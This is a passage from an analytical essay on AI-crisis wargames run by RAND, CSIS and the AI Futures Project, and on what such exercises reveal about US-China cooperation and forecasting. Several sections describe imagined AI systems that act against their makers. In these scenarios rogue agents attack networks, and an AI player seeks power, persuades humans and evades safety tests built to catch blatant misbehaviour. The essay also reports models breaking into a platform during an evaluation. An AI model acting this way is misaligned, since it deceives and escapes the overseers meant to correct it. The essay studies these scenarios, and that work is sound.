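Girven counted more than 1,400 hours of play over the series' first 52 runs, which works out to 13 or 14 people per run. RAND has published detailed accounts of only some scenarios. Girven also names a scenario called Cyber Surprise, but the findings most directly relevant to cooperation between the United States and China come from Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency.

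The players in Two Moonshots could not verify China's timetable for reaching AGI or the American company's claim to have already reached it. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. The players also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

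The players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed the dangers of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing that would serve everyone's long-term safety. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

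Everyone had received the same scenario, so the disagreement must have come largely from what people already believed. The six runs therefore don't show whether American advisers in general would race or cooperate. They suggest that anyone forecasting the advice should find out who the advisers will be and whether they fear China or the technology more.

In Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended on who had carried out the cyberattack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. Smith and colleagues stress that these responses are incompatible, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its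 close cooperation.

So the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also feared more attacks, and said that uncertainty about what was coming would push them towards more aggressive measures. This is worrying because the government would know least about the culprit in the first days, when the pressure to act was strongest.

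Once they learned from the second briefing that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said cooperation with China was vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing already in place. But they were also very worried that China or other states might take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter them.

The agreement among the four groups is less impressive than it looks, because the organisers told the players who did it, which removed the hardest part of the problem. In a real crisis the evidence might stay ambiguous for months, and a Chinese government might suspect that a "rogue" American AI was a cover story. Identifying the culprit might also depend on a company. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts that OpenAI itself revealed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Players had foreseen something like this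 when they noted that most of the expertise for analysing AI is in private companies.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, 11 of them in the all-official fourth group. RAND first looked for offices that dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with related responsibilities and people recommended by earlier invitees and its own AI experts. The sample therefore probably leans towards officials who already take AI seriously. A president's actual advisers might be slower to suspect a machine than people who have accepted an invitation to an exercise about AGI, who are primed to do so.

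The biological scenario, Viral Uplift, had more players and more runs but bears less directly on China. In it, several states and other groups race to get similar weapons after an accidental release. According to Shenk and colleagues, players debated whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. The players' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is a safer investment than any measure that depends on the scenario's details because it would also help against natural outbreaks.

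### A game with one side

The Day After exercises are not games by Schelling's definition, because they have only one centre of decision. Everyone sits at the same table, hears the same briefing and works towards the same advice.

The consequences are clearest in Robot Insurgency. A group might spend the first turn recommending a military build-up near Taiwan because it suspects China, then learn a week later in the story that AI agents were to blame, and recommend calling Beijing. A real Chinese leadership would have spent that week watching American ships approach, and might have moved its own forces, cut off communications or decided that the Americans had staged the attack. None of this can happen in the exercise, because the organisers wrote the second briefing beforehand.

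Four groups said that cooperation with China is vital, which shows that American players would ask for it. Whether two governments would achieve it depends on an offer, a reply and probably suspicion on both sides, which Schelling thought only a two-sided game could produce. In Intelligence Rising, where people do play China, late talks usually failed. The two results are compatible, since both teams in a failed negotiation may have begun by recommending that their governments cooperate.

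One-sided play is useful for preparation because it is inexpensive, needs no one who can speak convincingly for Beijing, and lets officials concentrate on their own government's weaknesses, which they know best. RAND's researchers study the interaction between states in other ways, including mathematical models and a two-player game called Breakwater.

### Officials and legislators in other exercises

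In RAND's European exercises, senior officials played their own country's cabinet. Criminals were misusing FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so moving against the company meant admitting a failure. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so any influence the government had over the first developer was now of little use.

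Shamir and colleagues observed that, without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, the officials debated what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. This observation supports the case for agreed triggers, but it also describes how real officials behaved, even if the designers had given them a situation that was hard to classify. The players also relied on the developer's own account of the risks, because their governments had no independent way to test the model.

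Officials in the European sessions disagreed about a question that did not come up in the American ones: whether to share intelligence on the threat only with a small circle of trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Shamir and colleagues conclude that negotiations between countries were too slow for the crisis and that governments should set up arrangements they can activate quickly. As in RAND's American exercises, the officials had no other country to negotiate with, so this conclusion rests on their judgement and the scenario's timetable.

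On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of the US Congress played against an AI opponent. The members came from two House committees, one on homeland security and the other on competition with China. A bipartisan group played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government.

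The scenario was set in 2027 and began with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were connected with AI, such as logistics software and sensors. A side needed three more tokens on a target than its opponent to win it in a given move. The legislators spread their defences, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. Red Kraken then targeted the software and data that the military's commercial shippers depend on.

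CSIS says the agent chooses its attacks in response to the American defences, which gives the attacker a large advantage under these rules. If each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target, an attacker who can see this needs five tokens to win a target and can therefore win four. The legislators may have learned something true about how hard it is to defend everything, but much of the lesson came from the scoring rules.

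CSIS thinks the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. It recommends that Congress fund more games like it and work with think tanks like CSIS to test bills against such agents. But the exercise did not check how accurate the mimicry was, for example by comparing the agent's choices with Chinese decisions it had not seen. It also cannot show whether the two governments would have cooperated, because players could place tokens only on things to attack or defend.

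Other officials have practised for AI crises in more limited ways. Breaking Defense reported on a US Army exercise, again set during an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027, in which executives from 14 technology companies and staff from US Cyber Command faced an enemy whose AI kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, since commanders under heavy attack might accept risks they would refuse in peacetime. If they would, rules for keeping people in control may be weakest in the conditions they were meant for.

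In March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, spent a day in Ottawa discussing five possible futures for AI in 2030. These ranged from a stall in progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, was one of the hosts. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that managing the risks will probably require rival AI powers to cooperate. They suggest that if those powers are unwilling, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that the powers could join later.

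The exercise was a discussion of scenarios, without turns or opposing sides. The organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected risks and sent participants a background paper in advance. The participants' support for cooperation is therefore better evidence of what a well-briefed group finds reasonable than of what Canada or anyone else would do in a crisis.

### How much prediction a plan needs

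A government cannot prepare for everything, so any decision about what to prepare for depends on a forecast, though a very rough one is often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that backup systems for power and water cost $1 billion a year and would prevent $500 billion of damage if AI agents attacked. They are worth buying if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 1 in 500. Officials who cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 5% can still decide to buy them.

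That reasoning underlies discussions of "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking under a wide range of assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting at the US Capitol where about 80 people, including two members of Congress, discussed such measures. Participants considered wargames particularly useful for testing assumptions and finding gaps in institutions, and thought officials should practice handling AI crises before one occurs.

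Unlike backup generators, a back channel to Beijing is useful only if someone there answers it and believes what they hear. Plans for deterring opportunistic attacks also depend on how other states react. To judge these items on RAND's list, a planner needs some idea of what those reactions would be, and the exercises that produced the list contain no evidence about that.

RAND also wants its exercises to do more than prepare governments. Girven calls the runs "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs of one scenario will let them judge which policies are best. They also suggest giving future players a tool that earlier ones asked for, such as rapid attribution, to see whether it helps. That would be a good test of the list, but it would also make the exercise a source of evidence about behaviour, so the players'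 resemblance to real decision-makers would matter again.

It is hard to establish whether such exercises leave governments better prepared, even though their organisers are confident that they do. RAND's favourite example of success is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, the idea came from a RAND game in 1961. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in 1963, after they had seen how slow their communications were during the Cuban missile crisis, so the crisis may have been what led them to act on an idea from the game.

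Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* uses pandemic games to warn that even well-designed games on an important subject may change little if their insights never reach key policymakers or fail to influence them. One remedy is for those policymakers to play, as they did in the European exercises. Two-thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. Unless they later enter government, what they learned will help in a crisis only if someone in office has read the report.

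## The view that games can help to write forecasts

The AI Futures Project says it aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, whereas RAND's researchers disclaim prediction. *AI 2027* tells a story, with dates, in which AI surpasses humans at every mental task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, wrote it with three colleagues. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, trends in computing power and AI performance, and comments from more than 100 people.

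AI 2027 was drafted one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped and drafted again the same way. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 could mostly extrapolate existing trends. From 2027 on, the story depends on how presidents, executives and AI systems react to one another. There is no trend to extrapolate for that, so games were used to help forecast those reactions.

### How the exercise works

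In the standard version, play starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms its best engineers at coding. China has stolen a copy, and both sides are using the AI to speed up their research. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes this as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team doubts that governments will intervene in a big way before then, or that any company will be secure enough to keep China out. It expects governments to consider extreme moves after that point, so it wants people to act out what happens next.

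The exercise takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Some runs add Europe or the company's safety team to the usual roles of governments, company, public and AI. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Players are supposed to do what their character realistically would, given what it knows and wants, whereas Intelligence Rising gives its teams victory conditions. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance moved the scenario's start to January 2028 for its run on 26 July 2026.

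The AI player's dice rolls can give the AI good, bad or mixed goals. In the written scenario, the most advanced AI is already working against its makers by September 2027. Players can therefore explore branches that the written scenario leaves out.

The players have much less control over how fast AI improves. In the game Adler played, the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and a facilitator from the team guided the session. The players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Adler, who played the AI, pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than his. If the AI player proposes a mediocre plan to take over a company, the facilitator has to guess what a far cleverer plan would have achieved, and nobody at the table has any experience of that.

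Most runs end with someone building superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. Every run includes cyberattacks, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few have escalated into a world war. Sometimes governments barely pay attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The outcomes in Intelligence Rising were similar, but its team describes the range of endings without saying how many runs ended in each.

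### What a lone writer would miss

Kokotajlo and his co-authors defend the exercises mainly by arguing that they force people to be concrete. A player has to name a specific move, which the other players then try to stop, whereas someone writing alone can simply say that a very intelligent AI would find some way to win. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that playing gave them a much better sense of the strategic landscape, but their explanation includes no example of a step they would otherwise have missed.

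A later session produced two plausible examples. In the first, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining stock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 million AI chips and Taiwan makes 3 million a month. A month's output adds 3% to the stock. If missiles destroy 70 million chips, the same output adds 10%, so the relative gain from seizing the factories more than triples. Somebody writing about a strike on data centres could easily forget to consider how it affects Taiwan.

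The other example came from a power struggle inside an American AI company. One of the AI's goals was to follow its written rules, and the players used OpenAI's published rules for its models as a guide. The players read these rules as putting principles such as human rights first, then the standing instructions from whoever operates the system. So it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

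Both are useful to a forecaster for the same reason that the compromised telephones in Robot Insurgency are useful to a planner. Once someone has pointed them out, anyone can check the reasoning without trusting the game. But the forecaster cannot learn from the game how likely missile strikes on data centres are.

Concrete detail can also mislead, because it makes a story more convincing while each added step makes the story less likely to come true as written. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before, all ten will happen about 11% of the time. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, has found that working through scenarios can lead people to overestimate how likely they are. "AI 2027" does present its scenario as one of many possible futures, and it compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

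### Two sessions, two leaders who wanted a pause

The team has also run variants with a different set of leaders. Two of these are directly relevant to cooperation between the United States and China, and one person played in both.

In the first game, the American president was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs easily won the second game, in which China's leaders were the worried and competent ones. They found both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, so the American government and the leading American company did not much care about the risk of an AI takeover.

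The explanation offered afterwards was that the United States had more bargaining power. If talks fail, it can expect to win the AI race, at some risk that the AI takes over, while China can expect to lose and so will accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. In the first session, the Chinese team sought support for a counterproposal to the American terms, but even Brazil, a trading partner, wouldn't back it because it was afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, the United States was ahead and unwilling to deal, and China had nothing to offer it.

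To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose the future is worth 10 in total. A race gives the United States 9 and China 1, unless the AI takes over, in which case both get nothing. An agreement removes that danger and gives each country 5. An American president who puts the chance of a takeover at 60% expects 3.6 from racing and prefers the agreement, while one who puts it at 10% expects 8.1 and refuses. China can never expect more than 1 from racing, so it accepts the agreement whatever it believes about the risk, and the outcome depends only on the American estimate.

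In the model, China still has a way out. It could offer the sceptical president 8.5 and keep 1.5, and both would do better than by racing. This works only if the Americans trust that they won't lose their lead by pausing and there is time to negotiate, but the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo, who designed the game, thought that China could have played more aggressively, so he did not regard the result as settled.

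Each variant was run only once, and the sessions may have differed in more than the leader, since dice determine the AI's goals. In the second session the AI was power-hungry but had some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The AI also gained influence early through persuasion and exploited every conflict between the humans. The person who played in both sessions was not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games. A facilitator who shared that doubt might have ruled differently, and China might have had longer to make its case.

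Even if a hundred runs came out the same way, they would show only that, under the game's assumptions, an American leader who wants a pause matters far more than a Chinese one who does. A forecaster would still need another source for the probability that the United States will have such a leader, because the organisers chose to include one in the game.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments agree to delay superintelligence by a decade. *AI 2040* calls this agreement Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview that Kokotajlo recorded that month, the team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the chance of a deal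 without total catastrophe is about 8.5%, and an easy win in the game does not make a deal more likely.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes this criticism of the written scenario. He notes that its individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15%, and that their analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. He argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs.

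The complaint seems right about feasibility, and it applies to the first session too. But assuming a willing president is a fair way to test whether willingness would be enough. If the pause had collapsed even with a keen and capable American leader, that would have been bad news for the plan. The plan passed this easy test, which is some evidence in its favor, but weaker than the evidence a failure would have given against it.

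### When the same people write the game and the forecast

Kokotajlo's team decides where the game starts, how fast AI improves and what goals the AI might have, and it has often supplied the facilitator. The same team then writes the forecast, so if the game and the forecast agree, that may only be because both reflect the team's assumptions.

In the second session, the Chinese team wanted a pause but failed to get one. This matches *AI 2027*, in which China has an interest in an arms control treaty by August 2027 but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The match is limited evidence for the forecast, because the scenario and the game both assume a large American advantage in computing power. American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power in the scenario and China has 10%, and a similar imbalance was part of the reason China had so little leverage in the game.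 The leading American company has 20% of the world's computing power in the scenario, and its AIs made up 20% of all AIs at the start of the game. If the real American advantage is smaller, the forecast and the game are wrong for the same reason.

The objection is much stronger for some features of a run than for others.

| Feature of a run | Who decides it | What agreement with *AI 2027* adds |
|---|---|---|
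| Starting date and China's theft of the AI | Designers | Nothing |
| Speed of AI progress | Designers, from their forecast | Nothing |
| Chance that the AI has bad goals | Designers' range of goals, then dice | Nothing |
| Whether a takeover or attack succeeds | Facilitator, sometimes with dice | Little |
| Whom players threaten, trust or betray | Players | Something, if they did not get it from the scenario |

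The condition in the last row has become harder to meet since *AI 2027* was published. The Montréal organisers recommended it as background reading, so a player unsure how an American president would treat a Chinese offer can find an answer there. The exercises that informed the scenario took place before its publication, so their players could not have copied the finished version. That makes them better evidence, though they still began from the designers' assumptions.

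The authors have partly answered this criticism. They say they are not particularly attached to their scenario, and they offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. They also asked a separate forecasting group, FutureSearch, to estimate when the main AI milestones would arrive. Above all, they argue that concrete public predictions let everyone see years later who was right.

A follow-up to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* announced two bets with sceptics, which outsiders will judge. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI will not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario will prove less accurate than one Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The team wins $800 if Kulveit is wrong and pays $100 if he is right. It comes out ahead on average if its chance of winning is above one in nine, so taking the bet shows only modest confidence.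 Basch's bet concerns the milestone from which the game starts, so it cannot test anything that happens in play. Kulveit's bet comes closer to testing what happens in play, since the judges will assess the scenario as of April 2028.

The early successes of *AI 2027* are also weak evidence that games help to write forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But that prediction comes from the part of the scenario based mostly on trends, and the months that the exercise covers have not happened yet.

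A more direct remedy is for other people to change the assumptions. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how an animal welfare group ran the exercise once unchanged, then wrote its own starting scenario and added roles such as meat companies and funders. That shows outsiders can adapt the format, although a game about animal welfare is little evidence about how Washington and Beijing would behave. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the team looked for a developer to build a version that millions of people could play, with language models playing the other roles. A reader interested in the job replied that the published summary had hardly any information about the mechanics, which critics would also need to work out which assumption produced a result.

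The AI Futures Project still sees games and detailed scenarios as central to its work. *Plan A*, its follow-up post on further research, argues that a plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has gamed it out concretely, even once. It calls for equally detailed scenarios of rival plans, including an indefinite halt to frontier AI and a single international project to develop it. The post acknowledges that the team knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI, and asks people who understand those politics to work out how the Chinese Communist Party would view a deal. In a game, the player representing China has to make that judgment in the first hour, usually without such help.

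## The view that games count as evidence when run as experiments

The player who represents China may guess wrongly about how Beijing would behave, and another player may guess no better. Researchers who run experimental wargames try to get around this by testing only whether changing one feature of the situation changes players' choices. The players can be imperfect stand-ins for a government as long as the change would affect a real government in much the same way.

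*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames for studying rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe, and crises over advanced AI are both. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) lists what a game needs to work as an experiment. Researchers must assign players to different versions of the game at random, repeat each version many times, and change one thing at a time. They should record choices automatically where they can, and players must be free to act in ways that contradict the researchers' hypothesis.

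Most policy games fall short as experiments because organisers almost never repeat them with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions, so nobody can test whether a result was due to chance. Letchford and colleagues give the example of a tabletop exercise on an AI arms race run by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Resistance to changing this is partly cultural. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes "guild-like communities" around wargaming that have often resisted the methods of social science.

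### Why one run cannot identify a cause

Suppose that half of all groups are hawkish and order a strike after any cyberattack. The other half are cautious and strike only if the briefing names China as the culprit. An organiser runs the game once, names China, and gets a strike. The organiser can't tell whether the briefing caused it, because a hawkish group would have struck anyway. Replaying the game with the same people and no named culprit doesn't solve the problem, because they already know the story and have argued out their positions.

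Now suppose the organiser has four groups and tells two of them, picked at random, that China did it. Two of the four are hawkish and strike whether or not they are told, while the other two strike only if told. The briefing therefore raises the share of groups that strike from half to all. But there is a one-in-six chance that the two groups told are the hawkish ones. Only those two then strike, and the briefing seems to raise the share from none to all. There is also a one-in-six chance that neither hawkish group is told, in which case all four groups strike and the briefing seems to have no effect.

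With forty groups, luck matters much less. All 20 groups that were told China was responsible would strike, and usually 7 to 13 of the other 20 would too. The organiser could see that the briefing mattered, and roughly how much, without knowing which groups were hawkish.

### What players knew about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an early 2023 experiment on AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They made decisions for Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split them into two groups. One group knew how Purple's military AI compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had military AI but not how far Purple had built it into its decision-making. The two briefing packs were otherwise the same.

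Purple's moves followed a script, though the players didn't know this. In the first round, a standoff, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 that ranged from mild diplomacy to severe military pressure. In the second, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, and four of Green's military advisers were among the dead. In the third, Purple hit Green's own early-warning radars and bomber bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the last two rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to attack, such as its sensors, communications or weapons.

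CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups on most measures. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, were about equally forceful in the first round, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The exception was the military response in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and those who didn't know about it used more force, though still without nuclear weapons.

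If ignorance of a rival's AI makes advisers strike harder, the United States and China have a reason to share some information about their military systems even while they compete. CSIS recommends that officials from the two countries talk before a crisis over Taiwan about how automation affects escalation.

But one significant difference is weak evidence. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. The players also discussed the crisis with others in their group. Those who lacked information about Purple's AI argued for "escalating to de-escalate", and one persuasive advocate could have swayed many of their choices.

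The findings of no difference are weak too, because the groups were small. If ignorance of the rival's AI doubled the share of players who favour a harsh response, from 30% to 60%, a comparison of 15 players with 14 would still miss the effect more often than not. CSIS's results are too weak to support its conclusion that AI will "augment but not fundamentally change strategy".

The two groups seemed to differ even in the first round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of option ten times. The other group chose it four times and leaned towards moderate pressure to test Purple's reactions. Each player made three choices, so a few people could account for the gap. CSIS warns that differences in age, gender and professional background could have affected the results, and would like future games to include the general public and more players from outside the United States.

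### What a larger sample can show

The next two studies are about nuclear weapons rather than AI, but they show what the experimental method can do with hundreds of players.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied cyberattacks on the networks that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Most scholars in the field thought the main danger was vulnerability, because a government that feared losing control of its weapons might use them early. To test this, Schneider and colleagues ran the International Crisis Wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half the players were professionals with at least 15 years of experience.

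Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan and chose from 16 kinds of action. Random assignment decided whether a team had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear attacks, and whether the neighbour had the same weapon.

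| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It has the cyber weapon, and so does the neighbour | 38% | 11% |
| Only it has the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Only the neighbour has the cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither has it | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about 9% did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. That is only nine or ten teams, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the probability that all the teams that used nuclear weapons would be from that half is about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less trustworthy because it amounts to about three teams.

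Vulnerable teams did not attack out of fear, although most scholars had predicted they would. Many of their players said vulnerability had made them more cautious. But some of these teams took a different risk by letting lower-ranking commanders or an automatic system launch the weapons if the network failed.

Schneider and colleagues did not expect players to trust their own cyber weapon so much while playing down the enemy's, because the briefings described both in nearly identical words. A result that surprises the designers is reassuring, since they are unlikely to have written it into the rules without noticing. It is harder to be sure that a designer hasn't influenced the result when that designer also decides whether each move succeeds.

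The control was imperfect, though. Over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon included one in their second plan, which weakened the comparison and may have hidden part of the effect. Schneider and colleagues had also made the weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, to examine the worst case. Their result therefore provides little evidence about the weaker cyber weapons that states are more likely to have.

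### One question, two methods, different answers

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) tested whether adding smaller nuclear weapons to an arsenal makes nuclear use more likely. Some strategists think such weapons strengthen deterrence because a threat to use them is more believable. Others fear that leaders will be more willing to use them.

The online game SIGNAL puts three players in charge of fictional countries on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, they build towns, gather resources, make and break alliances, and fight, and the highest score wins. Two of the three players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The players included people recruited through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and through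 Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

Reddie and Goldblum also put similar crises to 208 people in a survey, again varying the weapons at random. Their statistical estimates convert to these percentages:

| | Large weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |

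The smaller weapons made almost no difference in the game but nearly doubled the number of people who recommended nuclear use in the survey. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because the game's margin of error includes moderate effects in either direction but none as large as the survey's.

The second row leaves out the last round because players knew that the game would end after five rounds. Anyone who used nuclear weapons in the last round faced no retaliation, so some of the nuclear use may have happened because the game was about to end. Without that round, the smaller weapons seem to matter a little more, though the difference is still not statistically significant.

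The survey respondents were advising a leader on paper, whereas the players had a score to protect and live opponents who could retaliate. That may make the game more realistic, but the players were also trying to win, and they used nuclear weapons so often that extra weapons had less room to raise the rate. Ideally, Reddie and Goldblum would have checked both methods against real events, but they turned to experiments because there are hardly any real cases.

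### Timelines and preventive attack

A state may be tempted to launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining advanced AI, and that temptation depends on when it thinks the rival will succeed. A game with two opposed players suits this question of timing. RAND's two-player game Breakwater, described in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), deals with how beliefs about AI timelines affect the decision to attack.

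An example with invented numbers, not RAND's, shows why those beliefs could matter so much. Suppose a state behind in the race values its future at 10 if it catches up or reaches a deal in time, and at 0 if its rival gets decisive AI first. A preventive attack would hurt the state but keep it independent, an outcome it values at 4. Attacking is the better choice if the state puts its chance of losing the race above 60%. It might put that chance at 30% if it thinks decisive AI is ten years away, which makes waiting worth 7, but at 80% if it thinks decisive AI is 18 months away, which makes waiting worth only 2.

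The two countries' actual AI is the same in those cases, so an exaggerated claim by a company or a bad intelligence estimate could push a state towards war. The effect might also reverse when timelines are very short. If an attack takes six months to prepare and the state thinks its rival will finish in three, attacking would achieve nothing. A state might therefore be most dangerous when it believes its rival is close to finishing but can still be stopped.

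Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise also recommended more or less aggressive responses depending partly on how much time they thought they had, but RAND did not vary the timeline from group to group. Experimenters could give a random half of the pairs of players an estimate of two years and the other half an estimate of ten, then count the attacks in each half. Each pair would count as one observation because the two players react to each other.

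That would test whether timelines change players' decisions and whether restraint by one side calms the other. The CSIS games and the International Crisis Wargame could not test the second point because the players had no live opponent.

### What control leaves out

Critics object that experimenters gain control by removing much of what defines a crisis. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces a version of this dispute to RAND in the 1950s, where two divisions each built a political-military wargame. One division treated international politics as a science that quantitative methods could predict, and the other treated it as an art requiring intuition and judgement. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that they had to keep SIGNAL simple enough to identify causes, and that it doesn't offer the immersion of a tactical wargame or the contact with policymakers that a discussion exercise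 provides.

Wargames run as experiments can lose, among other things, the consequences of players' decisions. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider listed the ingredients of a wargame as human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. The International Crisis Wargame has few consequences because nobody adjudicates the teams' plans, and the second crisis is the same whatever a team did in the first. This made it possible to compare every team directly, but a team that relied on the cyber weapon never found out whether it worked. In the CSIS games, Purple escalated on schedule whether they had been conciliatory or aggressive, so players could not learn whether restraint worked.

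Games can easily leave out domestic politics too. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why scenarios include nuclear use when nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and suggests that the scenarios leave out how politically difficult that decision would be. A team playing a cabinet for three hours has no parliament to face and no party that might remove its leader. Players can add a little of this political pressure themselves. One player in the International Crisis Wargame reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

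Using fictional countries also makes the results harder to apply to the United States and China. CSIS used the fictional countries Green and Purple so that players' opinions of real countries would not skew the results. But in Two Moonshots, such opinions did much to explain why some players wanted to race and others wanted a deal. A real American cabinet would also have beliefs about China. An experiment that excludes such beliefs can measure the effect of AI on a dispute between fictional countries, but its effect on a dispute between the United States and China may be quite different.

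Experimenters can reasonably reply that whatever they leave out is missing from every version of the game. If the lack of voters makes all teams somewhat more willing to attack, the rate of attacks will be too high, but the difference between teams with and without a cyber weapon may still be about right. The rates themselves certainly deserve little trust. Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games that offered only large ones, and 9% of teams used them in the second crisis of the International Crisis Wargame, but neither number is a sound estimate of the chance that a government would.

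The reply fails when something the game leaves out changes the effect itself. Voters might punish a leader for attacking first but demand an attack after a humiliating theft of AI secrets, in which case a game without voters would get the difference wrong as well as the rate. Reddie and Goldblum's results suggest that this problem arises in practice, since the estimated effect of smaller weapons was almost nothing in a game but very large in a survey. A difference found in one artificial setting may therefore not appear in another, let alone in a real crisis.

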